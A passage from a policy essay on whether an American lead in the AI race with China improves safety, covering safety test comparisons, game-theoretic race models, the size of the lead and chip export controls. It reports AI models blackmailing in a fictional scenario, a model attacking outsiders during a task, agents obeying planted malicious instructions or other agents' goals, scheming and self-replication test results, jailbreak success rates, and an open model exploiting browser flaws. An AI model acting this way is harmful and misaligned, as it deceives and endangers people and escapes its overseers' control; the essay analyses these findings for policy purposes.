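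The law gives the United States less of an advantage. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But Trump rescinded the federal reporting order, and companies still largely choose their own evaluators. Since 2023, China has required a security assessment before companies offer many kinds of generative AI to the public. This rule is stricter on paper than American federal law, though officials have used it mostly to police political content. Clark, too, said the main sign of intervention his company found in Chinese models was an effort to make them conform to Communist Party doctrine. The power to order a company to stop without going to court could help in an emergency, but only if someone reports the emergency to the government.

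Outside evaluation is the strongest part of the case, although companies still decide much of what evaluators may publish. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. That may be a good reason, but the redactions also show how competition can weaken the openness that is supposed to make American developers safer.

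Chinese open-weight models are easier to examine in one way, because outsiders can test them without asking the developer. But outsiders can't see what a model did during training, which is when the trouble at OpenAI began. Open release also removes a safeguard. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, but a developer can't do that once it has released a model's weights. This is a reason to worry about losing control of Chinese open-weight models, but it applies equally to American ones, including Meta's.

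In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (writing as So8res, 2026) objects on moral grounds to justifying AI development by saying that others would do it worse. He isn't sure what a company should do if it can't stop the race, but he thinks one that chooses to build superintelligence takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to. Being somewhat safer than a rival is a low standard when the rival might be very unsafe.

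### What the tests of Chinese models measure

Reported incidents can't show which country's systems are safer, because companies in one country may disclose a larger share of their incidents. If American companies disclosed 60% of theirs and Chinese companies disclosed 5%, then 12 known American incidents and one known Chinese incident would mean that each country had actually had 20. Chinese companies also have fewer chips for running huge numbers of agents, so they might have fewer incidents even if their systems are no safer.

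Direct tests are more useful, and Chinese models do badly on most of the published ones. Several of these results come from Anthropic, which cites them in *2028* as evidence that Chinese safety practice lags behind American practice.

| Measure | American result | Chinese result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak | Reference models complied with 8% | DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% | Misuse |
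| 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons | Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12 | DeepSeek R1-0528 refused 4 | Misuse |
| Requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Refused far more often | Kimi K2.5 refused far less often | Misuse |
| Published safety evaluations | No matching count | 3 of 13 leading labs | Openness |
| Blackmail in a fictional company | Claude Opus 4 96%, GPT-4.1 80% | DeepSeek R1 79% | Alignment |

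The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran the jailbreak test. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. The gap between 94% and 8% is large enough to be hard to dismiss, and it means a criminal could get harmful help from R1-0528 much more easily than from the American models. But a model that helps a criminal who asks is doing what its user wants. The result is little evidence of whether the model would attack a stranger without being asked, as Mythos 5 did while trying to complete its task.

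Clark's test of questions about biological weapons also measures misuse rather than loss of control. It is small, and Anthropic ran it on a competitor's model. That model did badly, but Anthropic's own models were mediocre, refusing only about half the questions. The independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in April 2026, looked at requests for dangerous help, which is also misuse. Both Chinese developers have since released newer models, and their refusal rates may have changed.

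These results still have some bearing on alignment, because a company that spends little on teaching its models to refuse probably spends little on other safety work. If DeepSeek wanted R1-0528 to refuse malicious requests, 94% compliance also shows that its training didn't work as intended. If DeepSeek didn't much care, the figure reflects a lack of effort and is not evidence of how well it can keep control of a model.

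Another CAISI test is more closely related to loss of control. CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents would come across during a task, and found that agents based on R1-0528 were about 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow them. The American models of 2025 looked safer on this measure, but the test is partly about misuse, since the instructions came from an attacker. The American advantage also did not prevent a similar weakness in OpenAI's later models. OpenAI lists among the causes of the Hugging Face attack that its agents too readily adopted goals passed to them by other agents.

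The count of published evaluations measures what companies disclose. The ten of 13 Chinese labs that published none may have run tests without disclosing them, or may have run none. Either way, outsiders have less information for judging the risk, but developers that ran tests would at least know the results.

Chinese researchers do study loss of control. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested recent models for scheming, self-replication and other dangers. None crossed a red line, although some reasoning models crossed the yellow line on scheming and self-replication. Concordia's regular reports on AI safety in China also describe a growing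 body of Chinese research on alignment. Anthropic accepts that more people in Chinese labs and policy circles now worry about safety, but says that this hasn't produced practices equal to those in American labs. Anthropic may be right, but neither the research institute's framework nor the refusal tests show what DeepSeek or Moonshot does before releasing a model.

The blackmail experiment in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the most direct comparison of alignment in the table. It gave the same scenario to models from both countries, and DeepSeek R1 resorted to blackmail slightly less often than Claude Opus 4 or GPT-4.1, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Clark's conclusion. This doesn't show that DeepSeek is safer, because the experiment tested one artificial situation and all of these models are now old.

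### The comparison that would settle it

Järviniemi and colleagues have already built much of the right test. Somebody would still need to run Chinese models through the same 100 hacking challenges, and preferably through ordinary long tasks too, since behaviour in hacking tests may not predict behaviour elsewhere. The results would show how often each model harmed outsiders without being asked to.

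A comparison of Chinese and American models would have to match them by ability. In the British tests, attempted attacks became more common as models grew stronger, both from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. A weaker Chinese model might therefore look better aligned because it got stuck sooner. It would be fairer to compare it with an American model from some months earlier. The comparison would also need several models from each country, because one company's models range from 0% to 60%, and the result for a single pair could depend almost entirely on which models were chosen. The testers would also have to check how often each model suspected it was being tested.

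Even a perfect test of finished models would answer only part of the question, because developers' precautions matter too. Evaluators would also need to check whether companies in both countries notice misbehaviour during training, whether they can stop it quickly, and whether a worried employee can delay a release. METR has begun to examine these precautions at four American companies. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study of Chinese companies, or a comparison of matched models from both countries on long tasks.

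Without that evidence, Clark's claim that America can manage misalignment and China can't is far too strong. The leading American companies probably have a modest advantage in noticing and correcting failures, because outsiders examine them and because their staff and the press can speak freely. This advantage comes from openness, so an American company that reached the frontier first by rushing its tests and shutting out its evaluators would lose most of it.

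## What models of technology races say about safety

If American companies would lose much of their safety advantage by rushing, a lead helps only when it lets them rush less. Economists and political scientists have studied whether it does, using mathematical models of races in which each competitor trades safety for speed. These models are useful for finding what must be true for a lead to protect anyone, but they can't measure the real danger because the researchers choose most of the numbers.

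### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later papers extend or respond to. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

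A team gets 1 if its own AI works, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the follower is behind by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ.
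2. By just winning, the follower gets about *s* − Δ. By letting the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*.
3. The follower therefore holds back if *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.
4. The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the follower. That is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

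| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

Both sides can use this result. Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 removes the danger in the last case, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner would hope. Reducing enmity also helps, which is closer to what Tegmark and Ó hÉigeartaigh want.

A lead of 1 in this model is the ground a team could gain by abandoning every precaution, so a lead in months has to be divided by the number of months that full safety takes. If full safety took one to two years, roughly the extra time Amodei hopes for, a lead of 6 to 12 months would be between 0.25 and 1 on the model's scale. With complete enmity, the chance of disaster could then be anything from 75% to zero.

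In the model, the leader's safety depends only on the ratio of its lead to enmity, and a policy can change both. If chip controls raise the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also convince Beijing that Washington means to dominate it, enmity might rise from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety would then fall from 0.5 to 0.375, despite its larger lead.

If the two sides differ in enmity, only the follower's matters, because the follower decides whether to gamble. When America leads, the formula therefore includes Beijing's fear of an American victory but not American fear of a Chinese one. The White House's talk of "global dominance" could increase Beijing's fear, so it looks unwise even to someone who wants America to lead.

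### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also let each team's capability vary at random between zero and some maximum. The table applies their formulas to bitter rivals (*e* = 1) with a maximum of 2, so differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as skimping on safety.

| What each team knows | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
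| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because the leader is then likely to have a close rival. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Adding teams can then reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

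More surprisingly, information about rivals can push a leading team to cut corners. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or just spoil a victory it would have had anyway. Once all the teams know each other's progress, a leader with a close rival knows that it has to hurry.

That result depends on the better performer always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck, so that a small advantage raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Without luck, their model gives the same Δ/*e* formula. When luck matters more, states gain less by skimping on safety and usually skimp less. Knowing everyone's capability can then be safer than each state knowing only its own, because states that find they are far apart have less reason to skimp, and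 those that find they are close no longer skimp as much.

Chinese companies may be starting to keep their best models private. By this account, it is unclear whether that adds to the danger. Not knowing who is ahead, or by how much, might be safer if a lead of a few weeks would decide everything, but it would be better for both countries to know how far apart they are if luck and later effort matter more.

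Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's precautions affect the risk too. This is closer to the problem of losing control of AI, since the runner-up may build the same dangerous system a few months later. Each state then invests less in safety, because part of the outcome depends on its rival. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is complete, and the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each state chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered (unless it would have chosen total safety anyway).

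### A follower with little to lose

Unlike the first model, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a bigger lead sometimes does harm. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better or deploy what it has, choosing between a more powerful version and a safer one.

Between bitter rivals, a close race can be safer than a moderate lead, and a huge lead can be safer than either. A state that is level with its rival has reason to wait, since it may still win later with a safer system. A state that has fallen behind expects to lose if it waits, so it gambles at once if it also hates the idea of losing and its inferior technology has a fair chance of working. It would become more cautious if it caught up. A follower holds back if its enmity is only moderate or its technology is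 too weak to win.

This complicates the case for seeking a 12-to-24-month lead over China. Such a lead might be large enough to make Beijing give up, or only large enough to make it desperate. Stafford and colleagues' model can't show which, because its periods don't correspond to months.

A little experimental evidence supports the idea that competitors take more risks when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game is weak evidence about how governments behave, but governments could face the same temptation.

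Roussel and colleagues describe another way a lead can fail to prevent catastrophe. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be very bad. When the gap is larger, the leader may pause while the follower keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. The lead then makes the leader careful, as advocates of a lead promise, but people could still lose control of the follower's system.

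### When sharing safety research helps

Safety research can also lead states to take more risk, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. As a hypothetical example, suppose a powerful system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and a weaker one has a 5% chance, so two cautious governments use the weaker one. Researchers then reduce the powerful system's risk to 15%. If both governments now consider it safe enough and switch to it, the risk each one runs rises from 5% to 15%.

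The same discovery would halve the risk if they had already been using the powerful system. So sharing partial advances in safety is most clearly useful in a bitter race, where states are already taking the worst risks. Rendall and colleagues propose that one country should give away its alignment research. This looks better when relations are worse, but governments are then less willing to share. A complete solution to alignment would help however bitter the race was.

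*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer if both sides do better by keeping it. When the prize for winning is large, though, whether such a bargain can prevent a race depends on how far the leader is ahead.

### Does a greater danger stop the race?

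Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, competitors would not slow down, however bad the potential disaster.

A simplified version shows why. Let *V* be the value of winning, *D* the cost of a disaster to each competitor and *p* its probability, which is the same whoever deploys the AI. Deploying first is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*. If waiting only means that the rival deploys instead, waiting is worth −*pD*. The difference is (1 − *p*)*V*, which doesn't depend on *D*, so deploying first is better however terrible the disaster would be. Tan also expects smaller accidents to make no difference, because they leave the value of winning intact.

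Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that once enough companies are competing, each continues to race even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dropping out wouldn't save a company from a disaster that another one caused.

This logic depends on the assumption that waiting does not change the chance of disaster. If waiting reduces that chance from *p* to *q*, the advantage of going first becomes (1 − *p*)*V* − (*p* − *q*)*D*, so the size of the disaster matters again. With *p* at 50% and *q* at 40%, waiting is better if a disaster would be more than five times as bad as victory would be good. People who think extinction is possible would rate the disaster as far worse than that.

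Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a more hopeful conclusion than Tan does, according to Tan's summary. It models the choice before a race has started, and finds that both sides can stick to safe development if the harm to them from misalignment would outweigh the gain from being first. Much therefore depends on whether governments believe their rival has already committed to racing.

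*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and continuously adjust their speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate that is slower than AI could advance. There is no risk until the most capable AI gets ahead of that knowledge.

The result depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead. In one example, a risk measure summarises the danger of racing. If it is below 0.5, the firms can't keep up a permanent slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or a slowdown can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 1, racing at full speed regardless of the other firm no longer makes sense. The middle range resembles Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. The example also suggests why Trump's remark about things that won't happen matters, since a leader who puts the danger near zero has no selfish reason to slow down.

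In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when two firms successfully slow down, the leader stops until the other catches up, and then both advance no faster than safety does. The leader is willing to give up its whole lead because it expects the other firm to keep to that limit too. If safety is too far behind when this starts, the leader prefers to keep racing.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Hidden models make it harder, because a firm can get further ahead before its rival notices and responds. The paper is about companies but suggests the results might also apply to the United States and China.

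### The nearest rival may be another American company

Many of these models treat a country as a single competitor. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one between the superpowers and one among a handful of companies. The lead that matters for safety is the lead over whichever competitor puts the most pressure on the leader, and that may well be another company in the same country.

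The leader has to deter every rival, so its safety is the lowest value that the Δ/*e* formula gives for any of them. Suppose full safety takes 12 months, and an American company is two months ahead of another American company and nine months ahead of China. If China's enmity is complete (*e* = 1), it allows a safety level of 9/12, or 0.75. If the American rival's enmity is 0.5, it allows only (2/12)/0.5, or about 0.33. The leader therefore chooses 0.33 and has a 67% chance of causing a disaster.

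Extending the lead over China from nine months to 15 wouldn't change that number. But if the two American companies could bind each other to go slowly, the chance of disaster would fall to 25% with the nine-month lead and to zero with the 15-month lead. This is the best argument in the models for the second step of Amodei's plan, coordination among companies in democracies.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the domestic race from the time AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, companies divide their computing power among serving customers, safety and developing more capable AI, and a disaster at any one company ruins them all.

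| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the table is not a forecast. The amount of safety a company demands in exchange for a month's delay is more informative. Under a common rule, the three companies would accept the delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard (roughly, the total risk) by 0.25 percentage points. When they race, each demands a reduction of about 8.3 points, because it might lose the commercial prize and counts only its own third of the danger. The prize accounts for most of the difference, even though a one-year head start over two evenly matched rivals gives a company only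 a 55% chance of winning it.

If one company alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow down somewhat and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction when the rule binds everyone. UChicago Harris (2026), explaining the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, is more optimistic, reporting that one company's credible promise to go slowly should make competitors slow down too. Gan's result points in the same direction but suggests that the effect could be modest.

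More safety work also reduces the risk much less without a limit on speed. If every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%, because they would also put more into capabilities. A common rule with the same safety effort would reduce it to 4%. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September 2026 that calls for audits and internal controls but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an accord could reduce the risk somewhat but wouldn't slow the race.

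Gan also finds that companies would stop racing if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, because none could get ahead. But Chinese companies could read this research too, so the policy that would reduce racing among American companies the most would also give away much of the American lead.

### Where the assumptions bend the results

In the first model, safety only slows a team down. Rendall and colleagues likewise think building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. But a commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the first model, suggests teams would need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. Customers don't want an agent that cheats on its task, so companies have a commercial reason to make their systems safer in some ways. The race would then discourage only the precautions that cost companies more than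 they earn back. These may include the ones that matter most for preventing loss of control, such as holding back a model that customers already like.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that any team can make its AI completely safe by taking enough time. If nobody knows how to get the safety level above 0.3, the chance of disaster is at least 70%, however long the lead is. In effect, Tegmark objects to racing because he thinks this maximum is very low.

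The assumption that a disaster harms everyone equally fits extinction but not smaller accidents. In the worst case in the first table, with a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, if a disaster caused by the leader left the follower with a payoff of 0.2 instead of nothing, the follower would have more to lose by gambling, and the leader could raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.33. If instead the follower could cause a disaster and escape most of the harm, it would be more willing to gamble, and the leader would have to be less careful.

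The first model assigns each team its capability before the race begins, so it leaves out any harm done in gaining the lead, such as making companies less careful or persuading China to race.

### What happened in earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their results with Cold War history, treating the American missile build-up as an example of a country taking risks because it wrongly thinks it is behind. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". By 1961 Washington had learned that the Soviets had four such missiles, compared with 40 American ones.

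Their own figures don't fit that explanation very well. The false alarm may have started the build-up, but the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it produced nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead.

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 fits their model better. President Eisenhower had underestimated Soviet progress and hadn't hurried the American satellite programme. When he saw how close the race was, he sped it up, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik.

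The Manhattan Project is the closest parallel to a dangerous AI race. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more time for calculations and tests. Fear of a German bomb was one reason to hurry. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with no rival in reach always chooses full safety because it has no other reason to go fast, but real leaders can have other reasons. Germany was the rival that had justified hurrying to build the atomic bomb. It surrendered in May 1945, yet the United States carried on and tested its bomb that July, partly because it was still at war with Japan. The test wasn't simply reckless, since physicists had by then shown that igniting the atmosphere was very improbable. Similarly, an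 AI company far ahead of everyone else would still have investors expecting a return.

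## How large the American lead is and whether it can be kept

In most of the race models, how careful the leader can be depends on how far ahead it is. Estimates of the American lead in late 2026 range from about two months to nine, partly because they measure different things and were made on different dates. The lead in compute is much larger, with the United States having roughly seven to nine times as much as China.

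### Counting the months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on an index built for comparing models over time and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368.

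The three-month figure depends on when the gap is measured. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. Moonshot had already released the model without the weights in October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Counting from that release, the company was only one to two months behind Fable 5.1.

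The gap in cybersecurity looks longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from China's Zhipu AI, scored 160. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) place that score between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

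Part of this gap is also waiting time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) was already discussing GLM-5.3 on 21 August, less than five months after a closed model first beat its score. The paper also warns against using one fixed set of benchmarks for models of every period, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. A test that has become too easy for the best models, for example, makes them look closer together than they are.

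The AI Security Institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and says it has broadly held since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on how long a task models can complete to estimate open models' general lag behind closed ones at about 4.4 months. It also finds that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But closed models may have started improving faster since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored higher in November than the earlier trend predicted.

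Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gives the longest of these estimates, six to nine months between the leading laboratories.

Nobody outside the companies knows the true gap, because it includes models they haven't released. Suppose American companies hold their best models for four months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for two. If the measured gap were three months, the true gap would be five. If Chinese companies held their models longer than American companies did, the true gap would be smaller than the measured one. Fedasiuk (2026) thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable (*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*), which would make measurements based on open weights steadily less informative.

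### Counting the chips

Epoch AI tracks computing power mostly through customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacturing. The Taiwanese site Yam News (蕃新聞) reported in October that by this method China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but about 10% of the computing power, since it relies more on weaker chips. The American share of newly acquired computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

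Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one, and Parrack uses nine to one. The figure of 11 to one, from a study that Anthropic cites, is the advantage the United States would have if it tightened its controls. Counts based on where the chips are can also overstate the American lead. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

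Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years. The measured American lead is much shorter. His estimate may be wrong, or Chinese developers may get unusually good results from their chips, though he doubts it. If neither is true, much of the American advantage is being lost.

### How a lead leaks

American officials complain most about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers and so avoids much of the cost of working out how to produce good answers itself. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories collect American models' answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*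 (2026).

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China narrow the American lead. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. It is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

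At least one case is awkward for the official view. Anthropic let only selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview, so Zhipu could not have just opened accounts and queried it. Yet *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that GLM-5.3, which appeared less than five months after Mythos Preview, can also build complete cyberattacks without human help. Zhipu may have distilled other American models instead, but the case suggests that withholding one model gains only a few months.

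Theft could close the gap faster, as Aschenbrenner warned. Stolen methods take longer to use than stolen weights, because the thief still has to train a model, but they also help with every later model. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study to support his view that the companies aren't on track to keep out a determined state. Rohit Krishnan, in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, doubts that theft has driven Chinese progress, and notes that companies already protect weights worth billions. Both could be right, since a single theft could still erase a lead that has survived so far.

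American and Chinese laboratories learn methods from each other's published research. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI development by itself, points out that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now use.

American open-weight releases currently give away less than one might expect. The best, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 on the index that Raschka uses, below a Chinese model that was already free to download. Chinese open-weight releases matter more for criminals and other third parties. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

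This also shortens the time that defenders gain from a lead. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model worked out the flaw behind each fix and broke into six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Even if defenders find and fix a flaw first, attackers can therefore use the fix to identify the flaw and exploit it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

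China gets access to compute through smuggling as well as through foreign data centres. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to Alexander, the government agency responsible for stopping this has about $50 million a year for its work on chips.

### Does the leader pull the follower along?

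An American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers to the extent that they copy American models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for the United States to start slowing down before any international agreement. *America First* examines whether the United States could slow the whole world this way without a treaty.

The effect of an American slowdown on the lead depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models. Suppose the United States starts three months ahead and halves its speed for a year. If Chinese progress didn't rely on American models at all, the lead would shrink by six months, leaving the United States three months behind. If half of Chinese progress relied on them, China would slow to three-quarters of its normal speed, the lead would shrink by three months, and the two countries would end level. If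 80% did, the lead would shrink by little more than one month, and the United States would keep more than half of it.

Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. *America First* admits that its argument is speculative and says somebody should measure how much of each foreign release comes from American models.

In the British tests, the gap in months stayed roughly the same, but the models that anyone could download kept getting more capable, and by the autumn one was comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. Even if the lead holds steady, then, rivals reach any given level of capability soon after the leader. If American companies move faster and their followers keep pace, the followers also reach dangerous levels sooner.

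### Selling chips or withholding them

Anthropic argues for withholding chips from China on the grounds that China can't replace them with its own. According to a forecast it cites, the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have only 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. China also lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge".

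People who favour selling American chips to China have several arguments besides the spread of American technology that Nvidia and David Sacks want, and Alexander reviews them. China might not bother to perfect its own chips if it can buy American ones. Its engineers might learn to use chips more efficiently if they are scarce. A very large American lead might also frighten Beijing into catching up faster.

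Alexander answers that China has often bought foreign technology and built its own version anyway, and that researchers in both countries already work as hard as they can on efficiency. Anthropic adds that China launched its big chip programmes years before the export controls. The Chinese government has also limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to favour its own chipmakers, which supports their case because it shows that the government does not intend to stay dependent on American chips. But the limits also suggest that the government thinks it can manage without some of the chips the United States could withhold.

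Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. The ratio would fall to ten with smuggling at its usual rate, and to about two with large legal sales.

Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, finds a weakness in the idea of an American stack, which is that data centres full of American chips also help Chinese models spread. Anthropic has a related fear that if China can use American chips at home, Huawei will be free to sell its own older chips abroad.

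Nvidia has an obvious interest in the matter. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) compares the Chinese market's pull on Jensen Huang, the company's former chief executive, to that of Tolkien's One Ring. Anthropic has an interest too, since weaker Chinese competitors would help its business.

The two policies depend on different timescales for AI. Keeping customers dependent on American chips takes many years to work, and suits someone who expects AI to spread like an ordinary technology. Withholding chips works best if the decisive systems arrive before China catches up in chipmaking, which Alexander says China expects to take about ten years. Anthropic expects those systems by 2028. Sacks's case for keeping customers dependent is reasonable if AI is mainly a contest for market share, but it is hard to reconcile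 with the claim that the next few years will be decisive.

The United States loosened its limits on the H200, but by 20 November 2026 it had added new restrictions on AI chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists these restrictions among the tests of the truce between the two countries.

Effective export controls can change the balance of compute quickly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. At that rate, a country that received no new chips would lose about half its share of the world's total in nine months. Chinese companies could offset some of that loss by renting chips abroad. In May, Anthropic noted that American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

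### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation, assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks how much it would harm US national security. Under pacing, companies would hold back research, for example under a cap on the compute they use for it, but continue to deploy their existing models. He thinks the harm would be acceptable because the United States' real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not a few months in research.

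Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that its research would be about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. Research speed rises with only roughly the square root of compute, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

The American laboratory could therefore match its rival's pace of research with about 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Or it could use about 57% of its compute for research, twice as much as its rival uses, and still move about 1.4 times as fast.

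Parrack also compares how many AI workers each country could run. If America has nine units of compute to China's one, and each spends half a unit on research, China will have used half its compute. America would have 8.5 units left for running AI in the economy and the armed forces, against China's 0.5, or about 17 times as much. If three American companies each duplicated the research effort, the ratio would still be about 15.

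He adds that research at full speed may not produce the fastest progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Slower research would also give companies time to secure their models, and he thinks nobody can rely on the lead unless they do.

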